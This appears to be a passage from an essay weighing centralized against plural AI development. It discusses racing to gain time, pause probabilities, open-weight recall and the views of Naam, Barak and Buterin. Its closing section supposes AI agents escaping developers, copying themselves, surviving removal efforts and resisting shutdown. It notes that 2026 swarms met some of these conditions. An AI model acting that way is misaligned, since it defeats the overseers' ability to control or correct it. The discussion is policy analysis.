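Racing to gain time for safety work may also fail in practice, because rivals can speed up too. Suppose the leading lab would reach the dangerous level in January and its nearest rival in July, giving the leader six months for safety work. If the leader races harder and gets there the previous October, it gains three months, provided the rival does not speed up. If the rival copies its methods and also arrives three months early, the leader still has only six months, and the rest of the world has three months less to prepare. Unlike plan C, Amodei's call to slow down asks labs to start before they reach the dangerous level.

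A lead in AI can still be valuable. In early December 2026, American security agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI to gain abilities nobody was considering, and thinks some of the consequences could be terrifying, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. A company that discovers such an ability first can warn people before anyone else has it. That is a good reason to want a few months' notice, but a much weaker reason to let one company decide when and how superintelligence arrives.

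SURA is one of the few ways to slow AI that give nobody new authority, since each employee decides alone. But a company can replace an employee who leaves, perhaps with someone less worried.

### Two arguments from outside the movements

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and clean-energy investor who worked at Microsoft for 13 years, reaches a conclusion similar to Verdon's but doesn't argue from physics. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam 2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, in which nearly everyone has access to many. Naam admits that the Plural world will have accidents and malicious users, but argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those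 who want a Singleton.

The history of dictatorships is good evidence that concentrated power is dangerous, but history is a poor guide to extinction because people can look back only on disasters that humanity survived. One reader asked Naam to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam also presents too stark a choice, since many companies could build AI under a common limit without a single ruler.

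Naam (2026) is more flexible in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview published in November. He says that competition among several closed labs carries far less risk of monopoly than having only one, and that open weights add to the protection. If open weights turned out to be too dangerous, rival closed labs could therefore still provide some of the protection he wants. The interviewers also credit him with the argument that customers can switch between language models more easily than between operating systems, so no company should be able to lock them in. Easy switching might give buyers a choice of suppliers, but a new supplier still has to pay for training.

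Naam would also like people to use their AIs to check one another's. Suppose each of three AIs misses a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if developers trained them on much the same data, they may miss the same faults, and adding checkers will help little. So Naam's plan needs models that differ in how they work as well as in who owns them.

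Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and like Buterin he thinks such a background makes people fear concentrated power more. In the VentureBeat article *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026) also worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others than about AI itself.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that more computing power will make AI far more intelligent than people. He worries that power will concentrate by default, because the best systems need enormous data centers, but he says people don't have to accept this. The Californian hobbyists of the 1970s disliked the giant computers that companies such as IBM made, and their movement led to the personal computer.

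Barak is partly criticizing Amodei, who has suggested that AI systems might one day hand out resources to people according to what the AIs think is worth rewarding. Barak thinks that looks like a benevolent dictator. He doesn't want any one entity in charge, which he says "includes the AI itself", and he doesn't think a model's good character can replace democracy. He also doubts that the world can reach a decentralized future by centralized means.

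Barak bases his case against extreme caution on American history. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, but Barak thinks that in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He warns that pursuing perfect safety from AI will also take away people's liberty. His argument is persuasive about exaggerated threats, but spies and terrorists could not have killed everyone. People could judge those policies in hindsight because they survived both the threat and the response.

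Barak admires the checks and balances of the American constitution, which depend partly on human limits. A would-be tyrant needs thousands of allies, any of whom may refuse or talk, whereas an AI could use copies of itself. He recommends spreading AI's power through the way people build and deploy it, but says little about how to do this while the best models keep getting larger. His analogy with the personal computer depends on computers having become smaller and cheaper, and he acknowledges that leading AI systems are becoming larger and more expensive.

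### Stopping together and taking a model back

Safety advocates reply that spreading AI among many people makes it much harder for them all to stop. Suppose that each developer would independently agree to halt with a probability of 95%. Five developers would all halt with a probability of

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If each developer independently had a 95% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them would stop would be about 36% with 20 developers and less than 1% with 100. Real developers would not decide independently, since a government could order many of them to stop, and a frightening incident might persuade nearly all of them at once. But a government that can give such orders has some of the central power that decentralization was supposed to avoid.

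The token network Bittensor stopped a theft in 2024 because its core team could freeze the entire blockchain. If token holders had really shared control, they might have voted too late. OpenAI could likewise pause part of its training after the Hugging Face attack because it controlled the machines. If thousands of strangers had been running the same agents at home, no company could have switched them off.

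Open weights add another problem because a lab can't take back a model it has published, even if everyone later agrees to stop. A lab that holds a model back can still publish it later. Tests before publication reduce the danger without removing it, because users may later retrain the model or connect it to better tools. If someone discovers two years later that the model can help to design a virus, the lab can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but the people most likely to misuse it are the least likely to agree.

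*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, proposes releasing them in tiers. Developers would share more capable models after showing that they were safe in the circumstances, and withhold or restrict them if there was a credible threat of misuse. This is more sensible than publishing everything or nothing. But somebody still has to decide what counts as safe, and if they wrongly approve a model, developers can't recall the weights they have released.

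Whoever can recall a model can also take it away from people who have done nothing wrong. When the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, users abroad had no copy of their own to use instead. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee a quick response, as the delay before OpenAI's disclosure showed. The choice between open and closed models therefore depends on whether people could recover from the worst thing a model could do. If they could, the freedom to keep a copy may be worth the damage, but otherwise nobody should publish the model.

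### What would change their minds

Naam told the interviewers that his preference for plural AI would change if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". A convincing sign would be an agent that escaped its developers, kept acquiring computers and copying itself, and survived a serious effort by several companies to remove it. The swarms of 2026 met some of these conditions. Verdon allowed that AI might later develop a drive to preserve itself, and for him the clearest evidence would be agents that resisted shutdown when survival did not help with any task they had been given.

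Buterin lowered his estimate of the danger in 2024 because progress was slower and companies seemed more careful. He should raise it again if progress speeds up and companies become more reckless, and he now contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. If governments began to use a pause system against their rivals, he should doubt his own remedy. Barak asks people to be empirical about both the risks and the safeguards, so he would presumably accept tighter control if a serious danger appeared and the control was shown to work.

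Goertzel should become more cautious about speeding up everyone's research if a large company clearly builds AGI before he does. Crypto-AI projects could support their position by showing that token holders can halt a dangerous model by vote before it does much harm.

Safety advocates would have reason to worry less if successful attacks on hospitals and small companies, as well as large ones, became less common after very capable open models were released. One good year would not be enough, because they fear a single attack whose damage nobody can undo. But several years in which defenders fixed weaknesses faster than attackers found them, even as the models improved, would be hard to reconcile with the claim that only a few trusted labs can safely hold powerful AI.
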